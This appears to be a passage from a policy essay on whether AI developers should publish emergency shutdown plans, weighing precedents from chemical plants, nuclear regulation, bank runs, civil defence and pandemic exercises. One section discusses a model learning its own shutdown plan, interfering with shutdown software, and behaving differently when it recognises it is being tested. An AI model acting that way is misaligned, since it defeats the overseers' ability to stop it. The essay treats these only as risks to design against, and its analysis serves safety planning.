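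The restrictions failed within a year. In April 2001 the EPA accidentally posted restricted details on its website, such as the number of people a release could affect. These came from the plants' "alternative" scenarios, not their worst cases. An official noticed the error on 6 June, and contractors supplied a fix within hours. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information Management* (2002) blamed poor oversight of software testing, which had used only six sample plans. The leak is a good argument for Kerckhoffs's approach, because a confidential annex can leak through an ordinary mistake.

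On 20 September 2001, nine days after the September 11 attacks, the EPA took the whole database offline, including the parts that the Justice Department had considered safest to post. The information remained available elsewhere, according to *Homeland Security* (2003), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Environmental and public interest groups had already copied the database and put it on their own websites. Journalists had visited the reading rooms and published lists of the most dangerous plants in particular areas, with the number of people each threatened.

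Few other people visited the EPA's 17 reading rooms. The rooms had about 180 visits in 2002, some perhaps by the same people, and most had no visitors before September 2001. Supervised access seems to have done more to deter ordinary residents than to prevent the facts from being published.

The dispute has continued for 25 years. The nonprofit OMB Watch sued for the plans, and the EPA released them to it in July 2005 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2005)). The later changes, set out mainly in EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), concern chemical hazards, accident histories and emergency response, not the restricted estimates:

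| Date | What the EPA did |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Required plants to give information to anyone who asked |
| 2019 | Withdrew the requirement, citing the Justice Department's assessment from 2000 |
| 2024 | Restored it for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles, and opened an online data tool |
| April 2025 | Took the tool offline |
| February 2026 | Proposed restoring the tool without its map, with searches only by county or plant name, and ending the duty to answer requests |

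The tool was taken offline after lobbying by the chemical industry, according to Jacobin's *Trump’s EPA Has Made It Harder to Track Toxic Chemical Plants* (2025). The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in a comment on the 2026 proposal that too much openness helps terrorists and hostile states choose targets. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters, a campaign group, argued in *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025) that restoring the tool would save lives. As of 22 July 2026, the tool was still offline, but the reading rooms and the address tool remained available, according to EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*.

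The EPA wrote in February that it knew of no new data linking the publication of sensitive plan information to more crime or deliberate releases. It also cited research that found no terrorist attacks on North American processing plants since the 1970s, not counting attacks on transport or pipelines.

This is some comfort, but attacks are so rare that publication could increase the risk without anyone noticing. Suppose there would be an attack every 50 years on average with secrecy, and every 25 with publication. The chance of no attack in five years would be about 90% with secrecy and 82% with publication, so officials could learn almost nothing from five years without an attack about whether publication had doubled the risk. The most sensitive estimates were also never freely available as a complete national database, so publishing them in full remains untested.

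The case applies only partly to AI. A terrorist choosing among 15,000 plants needs help finding the most dangerous one, but the few frontier developers are already well known. Larkfield's closest equivalent to a worst-case estimate would be a list of its customers showing how long each could manage without the model. An attacker could use that list to choose when to disrupt the service and to see which customers would be hurt most. The emergency steps on Larkfield's card reveal much less about either.

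Several developers' plans together could still help an attacker in a way that no single plan does. If five companies each published how long they take to act on an alarm, a criminal could target the slowest. Reading rooms would offer little protection, because someone could compare five documents in an afternoon.

### Why nuclear plants have two plans

US nuclear regulation separates planning for accidents from planning for attacks. A nuclear plant's emergency plan is largely public. It sorts emergencies into four classes by severity and lists the conditions, including instrument readings, that trigger each one. The operator has long had to warn state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. Nearby residents receive instructions in advance, including what to do in an evacuation.

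The same plant's security plan includes the number of guards, their positions and how they would respond to an assault. Federal rules restrict these details to people who have passed a background check and need to know them for their work. The regulator publishes a general description of the attackers that guards must be able to defeat, but withholds the specifics.

A nuclear plant can publish the exact triggers for its accident response because publishing them doesn't change how a reactor overheats. Attackers might change their behaviour, so the plant keeps secret the triggers and tactics that depend on surprise. If an attack damages the reactor, the public emergency plan still applies, and it can still work even if the attackers knew that officials would be called.

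AI developers could use the same distinction. What Gruetzemacher calls accidental loss of control resembles the overheating reactor, so a company could publish the conditions that set off its automatic cut-offs. It has more reason to hide the signs it uses to detect a deliberate intruder. Larkfield's card uses one alarm scale for both, which makes it difficult to publish the cut-off conditions without also revealing how intruders are detected. Larkfield would do better to write separate triggers for accidents and intruders.

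### People stay just below a known threshold

Financial regulation provides better evidence that people exploit published thresholds. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. Someone with $27,000 who wants to avoid a report can deposit $9,000 on each of three days. Congress made this practice, known as structuring, a crime in 1986, even if the money was earned honestly.

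The prosecution of Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, shows how knowledge of a reporting threshold can change someone's conduct. According to his 2015 indictment, Hastert made 15 withdrawals of $50,000 each. After bank staff questioned him about them in 2012, he switched to amounts below $10,000, making at least 106 such withdrawals totaling $952,000. He pleaded guilty to structuring.

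Structuring is hard to measure because a shop with takings of $9,000 makes the same deposit as someone hiding something. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring cases in which the tax agency had seized money, and found that the money had a legal source in about nine out of ten. The sample included only cases that investigators pursued, so it doesn't represent everyone who avoids the threshold, but it shows that a published limit can catch many people other than the criminals it was meant for.

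Banks add up a customer's cash transactions over a day when they apply the $10,000 limit. They also have to report suspicious patterns below the limit, such as a long series of withdrawals just under $10,000, and they identify these using judgement and internal criteria that they don't publish.

Larkfield could combine a public threshold with private judgement in the same way. It could announce that a severity 4 alarm always starts the plan unless staff show the alarm is false, and that a lower alarm may start it. An attacker who stayed at severity 3 might then still trigger the plan, and outsiders could still criticise the company if it ignored a severity 4 alarm. This works only if staff sometimes act on lower alarms. Otherwise, a patient observer will learn that only severity 4 alarms start the plan.

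### An AI system could read the plan too

A published plan can reach a model through web search as well as through training. A model with search access may find the plan on the day it appears, even if the model's training has already ended.

Experiments show that a model can act on a fact it absorbed in training, though it won't always do so. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained language models on written descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that supposedly answered in German. A model later asked to respond as Pangolin could answer in German, even though its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. This worked only if the training text described the chatbot in many different wordings, and larger models did better. A plan that journalists and researchers discuss widely would appear in many wordings without any effort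 by the company.

Researchers have also found that some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. These findings make it unwise for a developer to assume that a model will ignore what it has read about its own situation, though they don't show that a model would use a contingency plan against its developer.

A developer can leave its plan out of its own training data and add a distinctive marker to the published text so that other companies can filter it out. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested filtering on fairly small models by removing text related to biological weapons from their training data. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, even after considerable further training on such material. But they could still use the information when a prompt included it.

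Filtering could therefore stop a model from learning Larkfield's plan during training, but not from using a copy it finds through a web search or in the company's files. A filter that removes the original document may also miss news articles that summarise it, and other developers may ignore the marker. Even a model that has never seen any version of the plan could guess much of it, because slowing a service before shutting it down is a predictable step.

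Larkfield should ask instead whether the plan would still work if the model knew it. If the shutdown command runs through software that the model maintains, the model might be able to interfere with the command even without having read the card, so keeping the card secret would not solve the problem. If staff can shut the model down through equipment it can't reach, it matters much less whether the model knows the order of steps. The exact triggers and delays are still worth hiding from it, for the same reason they are worth hiding from a human intruder.

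### Which disclosures are dangerous

A company can publish most of its commitments at little risk. Attackers gain hardly anything from learning who is authorized to stop the model, how soon the company will warn officials, what customers should expect and what must happen before a restart. Publishing the exact triggers for the company's response to accidents is also fairly safe if it keeps them separate from the triggers for its response to attacks.

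The real danger lies in details that let an attacker choose a time, a method or a victim:

- exact thresholds and delays for responding to an intruder or a hostile model
- the dates of surprise checks
- faults that the company has not yet repaired
- named customers and how long each could cope without the model
- phone numbers, code words and other means of access

Withholding the thresholds and delays has the highest cost, because outsiders need them to judge whether the company would act in time.

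The risk from these details may justify redacting them under a law such as SB 53, but it doesn't justify hiding the rest of the emergency plan.

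## Do published plans cause panic or build trust?

Larkfield could withhold every detail that would help an attacker and still frighten ordinary readers. The warning "we may shut the model down without notice" could alarm a hospital manager, even though it is of little use to a criminal. Whether the risk of alarm justifies secrecy depends on how people behave when they are frightened, which sociologists have studied since at least the 1950s.

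### How often people panic

People use the word "panic" for almost any strong fear, and researchers have never agreed on one meaning. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, describes two main uses. One is extreme, groundless fear. The other is flight in which people abandon even their strongest obligations, as when parents leave young children behind to save themselves. A hospital manager who reads Larkfield's warning and buys a backup isn't panicking in either sense.

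Flight of this kind is rare, even where it might seem most likely. One researcher, Johnson, studied a nightclub fire that killed about 160 people and a stampede at a rock concert that killed 11. Most of the people involved cooperated, and social order held. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* reports that the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance.

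A Swedish case comes closer to a published AI scenario. A radio station broadcast a fictional news programme about an accident at a nuclear plant, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. Quarantelli describes a systematic survey that later found fewer than 10% of listeners had believed the programme, under 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled. The survey is good evidence that journalists exaggerate panic, but weaker evidence about how people act on a warning they believe, since so few believed this one.

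According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, people usually panic only when they think they are about to be trapped, the ways out are closing fast, flight seems the only way to survive and nobody is there to help. None of these conditions applies to someone reading a contingency plan months before any emergency.

Mawson (2005) argues that people in danger often move towards familiar people and places, which may not be safe, rather than stampeding. If customers of an AI service behave similarly, Larkfield may find it harder to get them to leave a failing model soon enough than to prevent panic.

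### When running is the sensible thing to do

Most of this research concerns physical danger, and Quarantelli leaves financial panics to economists. That is a large gap, because a bank run can happen even when everyone stays calm.

In September 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Savers queued outside its branches the next day, and the queues ended only after the government guaranteed their deposits. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold investments at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new money. Customers withdrew $42 billion the following day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that.

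These two cases are the best support for the companies' fear, because in both the alarming news included a plan for dealing with the trouble. But the trouble had already started when the news came out, so neither case is much evidence of how customers would react to a plan published a year earlier.

Joining a bank run is rational because a bank keeps less cash than it owes to customers who can withdraw at any time, so those at the back of the queue may not get their money. A saver who thinks the bank is sound should still withdraw if everyone else is about to, and enough withdrawals can destroy a sound bank.

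An AI service lacks part of this mechanism. Customers who leave Larkfield don't make its model more dangerous, so their leaving doesn't cause the emergency they fear. But they may still compete for substitutes, which can itself cause a run.

Suppose that 100 hospitals use Larkfield's model and that other suppliers have room for 60 of them. The model slows down, and each hospital sees a 10% chance that a shutdown will follow. A shutdown would cost a hospital without a substitute $2 million. Trying to move costs $100,000 in staff time, whether or not the hospital finds a place. The expected cost to one hospital is then roughly:

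| | The other hospitals wait | The other hospitals move now |
|---|---|---|
| This hospital moves now | $100,000 | $180,000 |
| This hospital waits | $90,000 | $200,000 |

If all 100 hospitals wait, they would compete for 60 places in a shutdown, so each has an expected cost of $90,000 (10% × ($100,000 + 40% × $2 million)). If they all move now, each spends $100,000 and still has a 40% chance of being left with Larkfield, which adds $80,000 (10% × 40% × $2 million), for a total of $180,000. A hospital that waits while the others move finds every place taken, so its expected cost is $200,000 (10% × $2 million).

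Each hospital therefore spends less by doing what the others do, whether that is waiting or moving. A rumour could be enough to switch them from one to the other. But if suppliers had room for all 100, waiting would cost only $10,000 whatever the others did, and no hospital would have a reason to race.

A warning that the service may stop lets customers switch in an orderly way if other suppliers have enough spare capacity, but can start something like a bank run if they don't. This favours publishing early, because suppliers that learn of a possible shutdown a year ahead can add capacity, and hospitals can reserve it. A hospital with reserved capacity gains nothing by switching first, just as an insured depositor gains nothing by withdrawing first. Larkfield's promise of the previous model could have the same effect for hospitals if they believe it, but airlines would still have to compete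 for capacity.

### Leaders who are afraid of panic

Fear of panic can do damage even when panic is unlikely. Clarke and Chess's *Elites and Panic* (2008) argues that the people in charge may fear panic, cause it or panic themselves. Its examples include the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. *Scrap the Myth of Panic*, from The Scholar's Stage, uses their term "elite panic" for a fearful distrust of the public that leads officials to restrict information. People then can't protect themselves, and they have good reason to doubt the next announcement. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and they don't measure how often officials do this or how much harm follows.

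The best-known recent example is President Trump's handling of the coronavirus. In a recorded interview on 7 February 2020, he told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than even a severe flu. Later that month he told the public that it would disappear. On 19 March he told Woodward, "I still like playing it down, because I don't want to create a panic." The public heard the recordings in September.

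The recordings show that Trump knew the virus was more dangerous than he was telling people, and that he gave fear of panic as his reason. He may also have had other reasons, since he faced an election that November and share prices were falling.

The recordings also don't show how many people caught the virus because of what the president said, and nobody can observe how that spring would have gone if he had been franker. Other leaders were reassuring too. New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, urged residents to go about their lives and later said he had wanted to avoid panic. Tests were scarce, and state governors made many of the important decisions.

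The panic that leaders feared is easier to look for. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) points out that when Wuhan, Milan and New York went into lockdown, people were afraid but did not loot or revolt. The essay argues for one side and says little about the shortages. Shoppers did strip shelves of toilet paper, much as the hospitals in the example would race for 60 places. American share prices also fell by about a third between 19 February and 23 March 2020, although investors had sound reasons to sell when the economy was closing.

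### Britain's nuclear advice

In the 1970s the British government prepared advice for the whole population on how to survive a nuclear attack, and decided to hold it back until a crisis. Taras Young's history of the campaign, *Protect and Survive – Creating the Campaign*, describes 20 short films, radio recordings, newspaper inserts and a booklet. The general films would have aired on television weeks or months before an expected attack. Films on sanitation and burials would have followed as war came closer, and the booklet would have appeared late in the crisis.

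According to an internal memo, people needed to see the booklet together with the rest of the campaign, and the department "did not want to alarm the public". Cost also mattered, since officials expected to spend more than £1 million on printing and distribution, about ten times what the campaign had cost to make. In 1979 the Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, told Parliament that distribution would be "most effective at a time of heightened tension", according to Hansard (1979), the official record. The government had printed 2,250 copies, and most had gone to departments, local authorities, and police and fire chiefs.

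*Domestic Nuclear Shelters* recounts that articles in *The Times* brought the British government's booklet *Protect and Survive* to public attention in January 1980. The following month James Scott-Hopkins, a member of the European Parliament, warned that releasing the details "would cause unwarranted panic". Ministers published the booklet anyway, putting it on sale for 50p on 16 May 1980 rather than sending it to every household. The Hansard record titled *Protect and Survive* shows that the public had bought about 81,000 copies by July 1981, roughly one for every 280 needed for full distribution.

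The booklet met mostly with ridicule. It showed readers how to build a refuge from doors, suitcases and cushions, which History Today's *How Not to Prepare for Nuclear War* (2020) compares to a children's den. The peace movement also made use of the booklet. In *Protest and Survive*, a pamphlet for the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Thompson (1980) reprinted the warning about panic alongside other politicians' remarks. The pamphlet mainly responded to a letter by the military historian Michael Howard, who wanted civil defence to have "the widest possible publicity" so that Britain's threat to use nuclear weapons would be believable. Thompson replied that the political purpose of civil defence on these terms was to keep the population steady between the first nuclear strike and the retaliation.

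In October 1980 more than 80,000 people joined a march named after Thompson's pamphlet, according to Poster House's *Protest and Survive*, and 400,000 joined a similar one in 1983. The booklet was not the only cause of the protests. NATO had decided in December 1979 to station American cruise missiles in Britain, and Thompson wrote at least as much about the missiles as about civil defence.

The officials had expected alarm, but people argued instead about whether the plan was any good and whether the policy behind it was wise. Readers who laughed at the refuge had learned something true about how well the government could protect them. AI executives may be worried about a similar reaction, since the private exercises that Curi reported dealt largely with public anger. A company can reasonably dislike public anger, but it isn't panic.

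Secrecy had also made the advice harder to test. The Home Office tested it on council employees, partly because a broader sample risked publicity. The testers checked what people remembered but did not ask anyone to build a shelter.

People have come to exaggerate the fear the booklet caused. Young writes that some remember their terror when it came through the letterbox, although the government never delivered it that way. Embarrassment over the booklet also lasted. In *Emergency Planning*, a speech in Parliament, Lewis linked the booklet to later governments' reluctance to tell the public how to prepare for terrorist attacks. Officials later withheld the report on Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for a flu pandemic, until well into the Covid-19 pandemic.

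### Honesty can raise trust and lower acceptance

Nobody can know from history how much the British would have trusted a franker government, but researchers can better estimate how frankness affects trust by randomly assigning people different versions of the same message.

The largest relevant experiment comes from the pandemic. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, tested more than 13,000 people in representative samples, about half of them Danes and half Americans. The team registered its study plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Some participants read vague, reassuring information about a vaccine, while others read open descriptions of its good or bad features.

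People who learned about the drawbacks were less willing to take the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. An authority may therefore have to choose between getting as many vaccinations as possible this month and keeping the trust it will need in the next crisis. Petersen argues that when hesitancy is based on real drawbacks, officials can at least respond with reasons.

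The conflict is different for an AI developer than for health officials, who count a refused vaccine as a loss because they think most people would be better off taking it. If a hospital learns that Larkfield's fallback might fail and relies on the model less, Larkfield loses revenue, but the hospital may have made a good decision. The public loses only if customers leave a candid developer for a more dangerous one that publishes nothing. Requiring every developer to disclose the same things would remove much of that risk.

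Other experiments have tested what happens when bad news follows an announcement, which matters because some emergency plans will fail. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues gave 328 British adults either a confident or an uncertain government announcement about how well vaccines worked. Everyone then read conflicting information. Trust in the government and intention to get vaccinated both fell further among those who had heard the confident version.

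The difference in intention was 0.34 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56). If you picked one person at random from each group, there would be about a 60% chance that the one who heard the confident version had the larger fall. The effect is modest, and the interval includes very small effects.

Stedtnitz reports a similar pattern among 2,165 people in December 2020. Giving a range instead of a single figure for a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness did not deter people. When the results turned out worse than expected but still within the range, people who had seen the range kept more of their confidence than those who had seen a single figure. Larkfield could apply this by writing "in drills, shutdown has taken between 10 and 50 minutes" instead of "we can shut the model down in 10 minutes". The range would give an intruder a rough idea of how long a shutdown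 takes, so Larkfield might have to publish a wider range than the true one.

*The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on vaccines and extreme weather with about 1,600 people in total. Admitting uncertainty made people trust a message more when it contradicted what they already believed, and less when it agreed with them. If this carries over to AI, a developer that admits its plan might fail would gain trust among sceptics and lose some among its admirers.

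The doubt also has to be real. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention replaced a clear statement that vaccines don't cause autism with one suggesting that a link could not be ruled out. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) tested both versions in an online experiment with nearly 3,000 American participants (University of Copenhagen, 2026). People who read the new version rated vaccines as riskier and were less willing to get vaccinated. The effect was similar whatever people's politics, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*. A developer that lists remote disasters as if they were likely could mislead its readers as badly as one that promises nothing will go wrong.

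### What nobody has tested on AI

None of these experiments involved an AI company or a contingency plan, so their results may not apply here. A health authority that admits a vaccine's drawbacks usually isn't selling the vaccine, whereas a developer that publishes an emergency plan is warning people about its own product. Some readers will suspect that it is advertising the product's power.

In a Pew Research Center survey in August 2024, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The survey predates the break-ins of 2026, so the figure may have changed. Such polls also don't measure how publishing a plan would affect trust in the companies, so they are little help in deciding whether to publish.

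Researchers could run a fairly cheap survey experiment to test whether published plans cause panic or build trust. They might show each person one of four descriptions of Larkfield: no plan, a vague assurance, the public outline, or the outline with an admission that the last drill failed. They would then ask how much each person trusted the company and whether they would keep using its model. In a second stage, they could announce a shutdown and ask again. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, they would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,600 in all.

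A survey like that could measure the public's trust, but it would be less useful for studying hospitals and banks, whose managers are harder to recruit and may not do what they say they would. Developers are better placed to study them. Larkfield could send its outline to a randomly chosen half of its business customers a month before publishing it, then count how many in each half cancelled and how many arranged a backup.

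## Does publication make a plan more likely to work?

A plan can fail in an emergency even if publishing it doesn't help attackers or alarm customers. Supporters of publication expect outside readers to find the plan's faults beforehand. Decades of evidence from nuclear accidents, pandemics and oil spills is mixed on this claim.

### How nuclear plants rehearse

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. This advice applied to a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, then required every plant to write evacuation plans with local and state governments, as Westfair Online recounts.

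The NRC's 1980 rules set two planning zones around each nuclear plant. Within about 10 miles, officials had to be ready to evacuate people or keep them indoors. Within about 50 miles, they had to be able to keep contaminated food and water from the public. Advance instructions had to go out to residents every year, and some plants printed them in a calendar.

The plant and the surrounding governments also have to rehearse, usually every two years. Participants know the date but not the scenario. Controllers give them made-up instrument readings and problems such as a blocked road, and county officials decide whom to evacuate. Bus drivers may drive their routes, and staff at reception centres practise checking people for radiation.

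Evaluators from the Federal Emergency Management Agency grade the local response against written criteria. If they find a failure that could endanger residents, officials have about four months to fix it and show that they have done so. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor if the people around it remain unprotected.

No American nuclear plant has needed a mass evacuation since the rules took effect, so nobody knows how well these plans would work in a nuclear accident. A chemical accident offers some encouraging evidence. When a tank exploded at Taft, Louisiana, in December 1982, plans made for the nearby Waterford nuclear plant helped officials evacuate about 17,000 people.

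### The plant that never opened

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced in 1965 that it would build a nuclear plant in Suffolk County, New York. It soon chose Shoreham, where it expected to open the plant by 1973 at a cost of $65 million to $75 million, according to a reader's letter in Newsday. By the time LILCO finished the plant, the NRC's new rules required an evacuation plan.

| Date | What happened |
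|---|---|
| 1982 | Suffolk County hires experts to study evacuation, at a cost of about $600,000, and resolves that no plan will count until its legislature approves it |
| February 1983 | After public hearings, the legislature votes 15 to 1 that no plan could protect residents |
| July 1985 | The NRC lets LILCO run the plant at up to 5% of full power, for testing |
| February 1986 | LILCO rehearses its own plan, with employees standing in for county officials |
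| April 1986 | The Chernobyl disaster strengthens local opposition |
| November 1987 | The NRC changes its rules to make it easier to approve a plan that local governments reject |
| 1988 | LILCO rehearses again, and FEMA finds the plan adequate |
| February 1989 | LILCO agrees to sell the plant to New York State for $1 |
| April 1989 | The NRC grants a full-power licence, which LILCO never uses |

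The county's refusal mattered because, as Roberts (1986) explained in the White House memo *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, the NRC would not license a plant until the operator had tested its emergency plan in an exercise. Local officials normally took part in these exercises, but Suffolk's would not. *Evacuation planning for Lilco's Shoreham plant*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, reported that the plant had cost nearly $5 billion after 19 years. The final cost was about $5.5 billion, and LILCO's customers paid much of it through higher electricity prices.

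One interpretation is that scrutiny exposed an unworkable plan. The plant stood on the north shore of Long Island, which is narrow, so people living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to reach the mainland. Many people who hadn't been ordered to leave would probably have joined them on the roads, as happened at Three Mile Island. The sociologist Lee Clarke discusses Long Island in his book *Mission Improbable*. In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) adds that planners can't assume emergency workers will stay at their posts instead of looking after their families.

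The 1986 rehearsal revealed other faults. LILCO's staff were slow to deal with simulated accidents that blocked evacuation routes, and an NRC licensing board later ruled that the plan had fundamental flaws. Frank Petrone, FEMA's regional director, resigned rather than remove a statement that the exercise could not give reasonable assurance of public safety without state and county participation.

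The other interpretation is that the rules gave a veto to the plant's opponents, whom no revision of the plan could have satisfied. A 1983 filing in the NRC's records quotes the county executive, Peter Cohalan, saying that "Shoreham should never operate". Another filing there describes a 1982 county resolution that barred the use of staff or money for any test until the legislature had approved a plan. The accident researcher Charles Perrow advised the legislature in 1986, and his résumé, *Charles Perrow CV*, describes this as assisting efforts to oppose the plant's opening.

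The county's refusal also made the plan worse, because LILCO's employees, unlike the police, had no legal authority to direct traffic. Opponents could then point to a weakness they had helped to create. But the NRC eventually licensed the plant without the county's consent. Seven years of delay, Chernobyl and the political fight did more to close Shoreham than any final ruling on evacuation. *Showdown at Shoreham* (Davis 2018), a history published by the American Nuclear Society, also mentions large cost overruns.

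Both interpretations are partly right, because the county found real faults and didn't want LILCO to repair them. A fairer process would have made the county say in advance what an acceptable plan had to achieve, such as emptying the 10-mile zone within a set number of hours. If no plan could meet a reasonable standard, the plant was in the wrong place, and it would have been far cheaper to learn that before LILCO built it.

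### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, Britain spent three days rehearsing its response to an influenza pandemic. The rehearsal, Exercise Cygnus, involved more than 950 people, including staff from 13 government departments, the health service and several prisons, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020). An internal submission released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) describes a scenario designed to expose weaknesses and close to the worst that planners thought reasonable.

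Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) concluded that Britain's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. It found that organisations had planned separately and did not understand what a pandemic affecting half the population could do. The national plan was spread across a 2011 strategy and at least eight other documents. Local officials also doubted that care homes could look after all the patients hospitals intended to send them.

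The government accepted all 22 recommendations. It said in a ministerial statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020), that this work had produced a draft influenza bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. NHS England updated its guidance on managing a flu pandemic in 2017, according to another internal paper from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). But officials had completed only eight of the 22 when Covid-19 arrived. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from the rest.

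The public could not see any of this until the *Guardian* published a leaked copy of the report in May 2020. The government had turned down earlier requests for the report, and it released an official version that October. Campaigners quoted in Leigh Day's *Response To Announcement Of Publication Of Cygnus Report* (2020) complained that the official version was identical to the leaked one and left out the exercise's full findings.

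When asked why the report's publication was delayed, the Department of Health and Social Care replied that the government did not routinely publish such reports and that publication might have harmed the response to Covid-19 (Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*). The second reason can't explain why the report stayed private from 2017 to 2019, before the pandemic.

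Earlier publication would have helped care homes most. Over about four weeks from mid-March 2020, English hospitals discharged around 25,000 patients into them. A care-home manager who had read the report in 2017 would have known that the plan depended on homes like hers, and could have bought protective equipment or told the government she had no room.

Publication might have helped less inside government, because the ministers and officials who could repair the gaps already had the report. It could have put pressure on them to finish the work, but they might still have lost staff to Brexit work. It also couldn't have added what the exercise left out. According to the ministerial statement, Cygnus was not designed to identify ways of preventing a disease from spreading widely, which became the main problem in early 2020.

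Other exercises did cover some of what was missing. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, but the public did not see its report until 2021. Cygnus Reports, a website run by campaigners for disclosure, describes an exercise for family doctors that recommended remote consultations about a year before Covid-19. But the campaigners criticise most of the reports for stating lessons without specific objectives. Without such objectives, it is hard to show that a department has failed to act on a lesson such as "improve coordination".

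### What the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended

The UK Covid-19 inquiry's first report, published on 18 July 2024, concluded that Britain had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency and had planned for the wrong pandemic (NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry* (2024)). The government's only pandemic strategy focused on influenza, and on coping with the effects of the disease rather than stopping its spread. The government largely abandoned the strategy as soon as it was needed.

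The inquiry recommended a nationwide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It said governments should publish what they learned from any civil emergency exercise within three months, unless national security prevented it. Within six months, they should publish an action plan stating their response to each finding and which organisation was responsible. These deadlines would make it harder for a government to accept 22 recommendations and complete only eight without the public noticing.

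The inquiry also called for "red teams", groups of outsiders whose job is to challenge the government's plans and evidence. This could matter more than publication, because publishing a plan doesn't oblige anyone to look for its faults.

Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, followed between September and November 2025. It took participants through the emergence of a new disease, attempts to contain it and attempts to limit the damage. It tested a broader range of problems than Cygnus, which began when an influenza pandemic was already well advanced. Whether Pegasus improves Britain's preparations depends mostly on how many of the resulting fixes officials complete. Outsiders can track those fixes only if the action plan lists them.

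Secrecy can't fully explain Britain's failure, because the 2011 strategy was public. Anyone could have pointed out that it concentrated on influenza, yet it went nine years without a replacement. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an assessment by outside researchers based on public information, ranked Britain second in the world for preparedness and first for responding rapidly to an epidemic. The researchers could check whether Britain had published plans more easily than whether the plans would work, and anyone who scores AI developers' safety frameworks faces the same difficulty.

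### BP's walruses

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the largest accidental oil spill in history. The US government had approved BP's 582-page response plan for the Gulf of Mexico the previous year. An Associated Press investigation, published in The Christian Science Monitor as *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*, found that the plan listed walruses, sea otters and seals as local wildlife, although none of them lives anywhere near the Gulf. The plan also listed the turtle specialist Peter Lutz, who had died in 2005, as an expert to call in an emergency.

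BP claimed in its oil spill response plan that it and its contractors could remove 20 million gallons of oil from the water each day. About that much leaked in the first six weeks of the Deepwater Horizon spill, and crews skimmed off only a small fraction. The plan gave a 21% chance that oil would reach Louisiana within a month, but an oily sheen arrived in nine days. *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, a press release from the campaign group PEER, pointed out that the plan never discussed how to stop a deepwater blowout.

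BP's competitors were no better prepared. A congressional committee obtained the plans of BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. Waxman (2010) said in *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* that one contractor had written all five. Much of the text was identical, and four plans discussed how to protect walruses. Senator Markey's office adds that two of the other companies listed a phone number for the same dead expert. All five companies relied on the same equipment supplier and the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant in Kiln, Mississippi.

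The public had no chance to read the companies' plans. According to the Oil Spill Commission, which investigated the disaster for President Obama, the regulator rarely showed the plans to other agencies, invited no public comment, and did not release the plans after approving them. Once campaigners and journalists got hold of BP's plan, they found and reported the errors in less than two months.

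Publication would probably have made BP's plan more accurate, because a marine biologist could easily have pointed out that walruses don't live in the Gulf. It might not have made the response much better, because a great deal of the harm came from the inability to stop the well and collect the oil. The commission found that the response capacity described in the industry's plans did not exist. A reader can't discover that from the text alone, and an embarrassed company might have corrected the wildlife list without improving its skimmers.

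### Plans written to reassure

Clarke calls plans like BP's "fantasy documents", because in them an organisation promises more than it can deliver, and so they can't guide anyone in an emergency. He came up with the idea while studying the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, according to his essay for his publisher, the University of Chicago Press, *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*. The town of Valdez in Alaska had a plan for a nuclear attack, but he found none there for a large oil spill.

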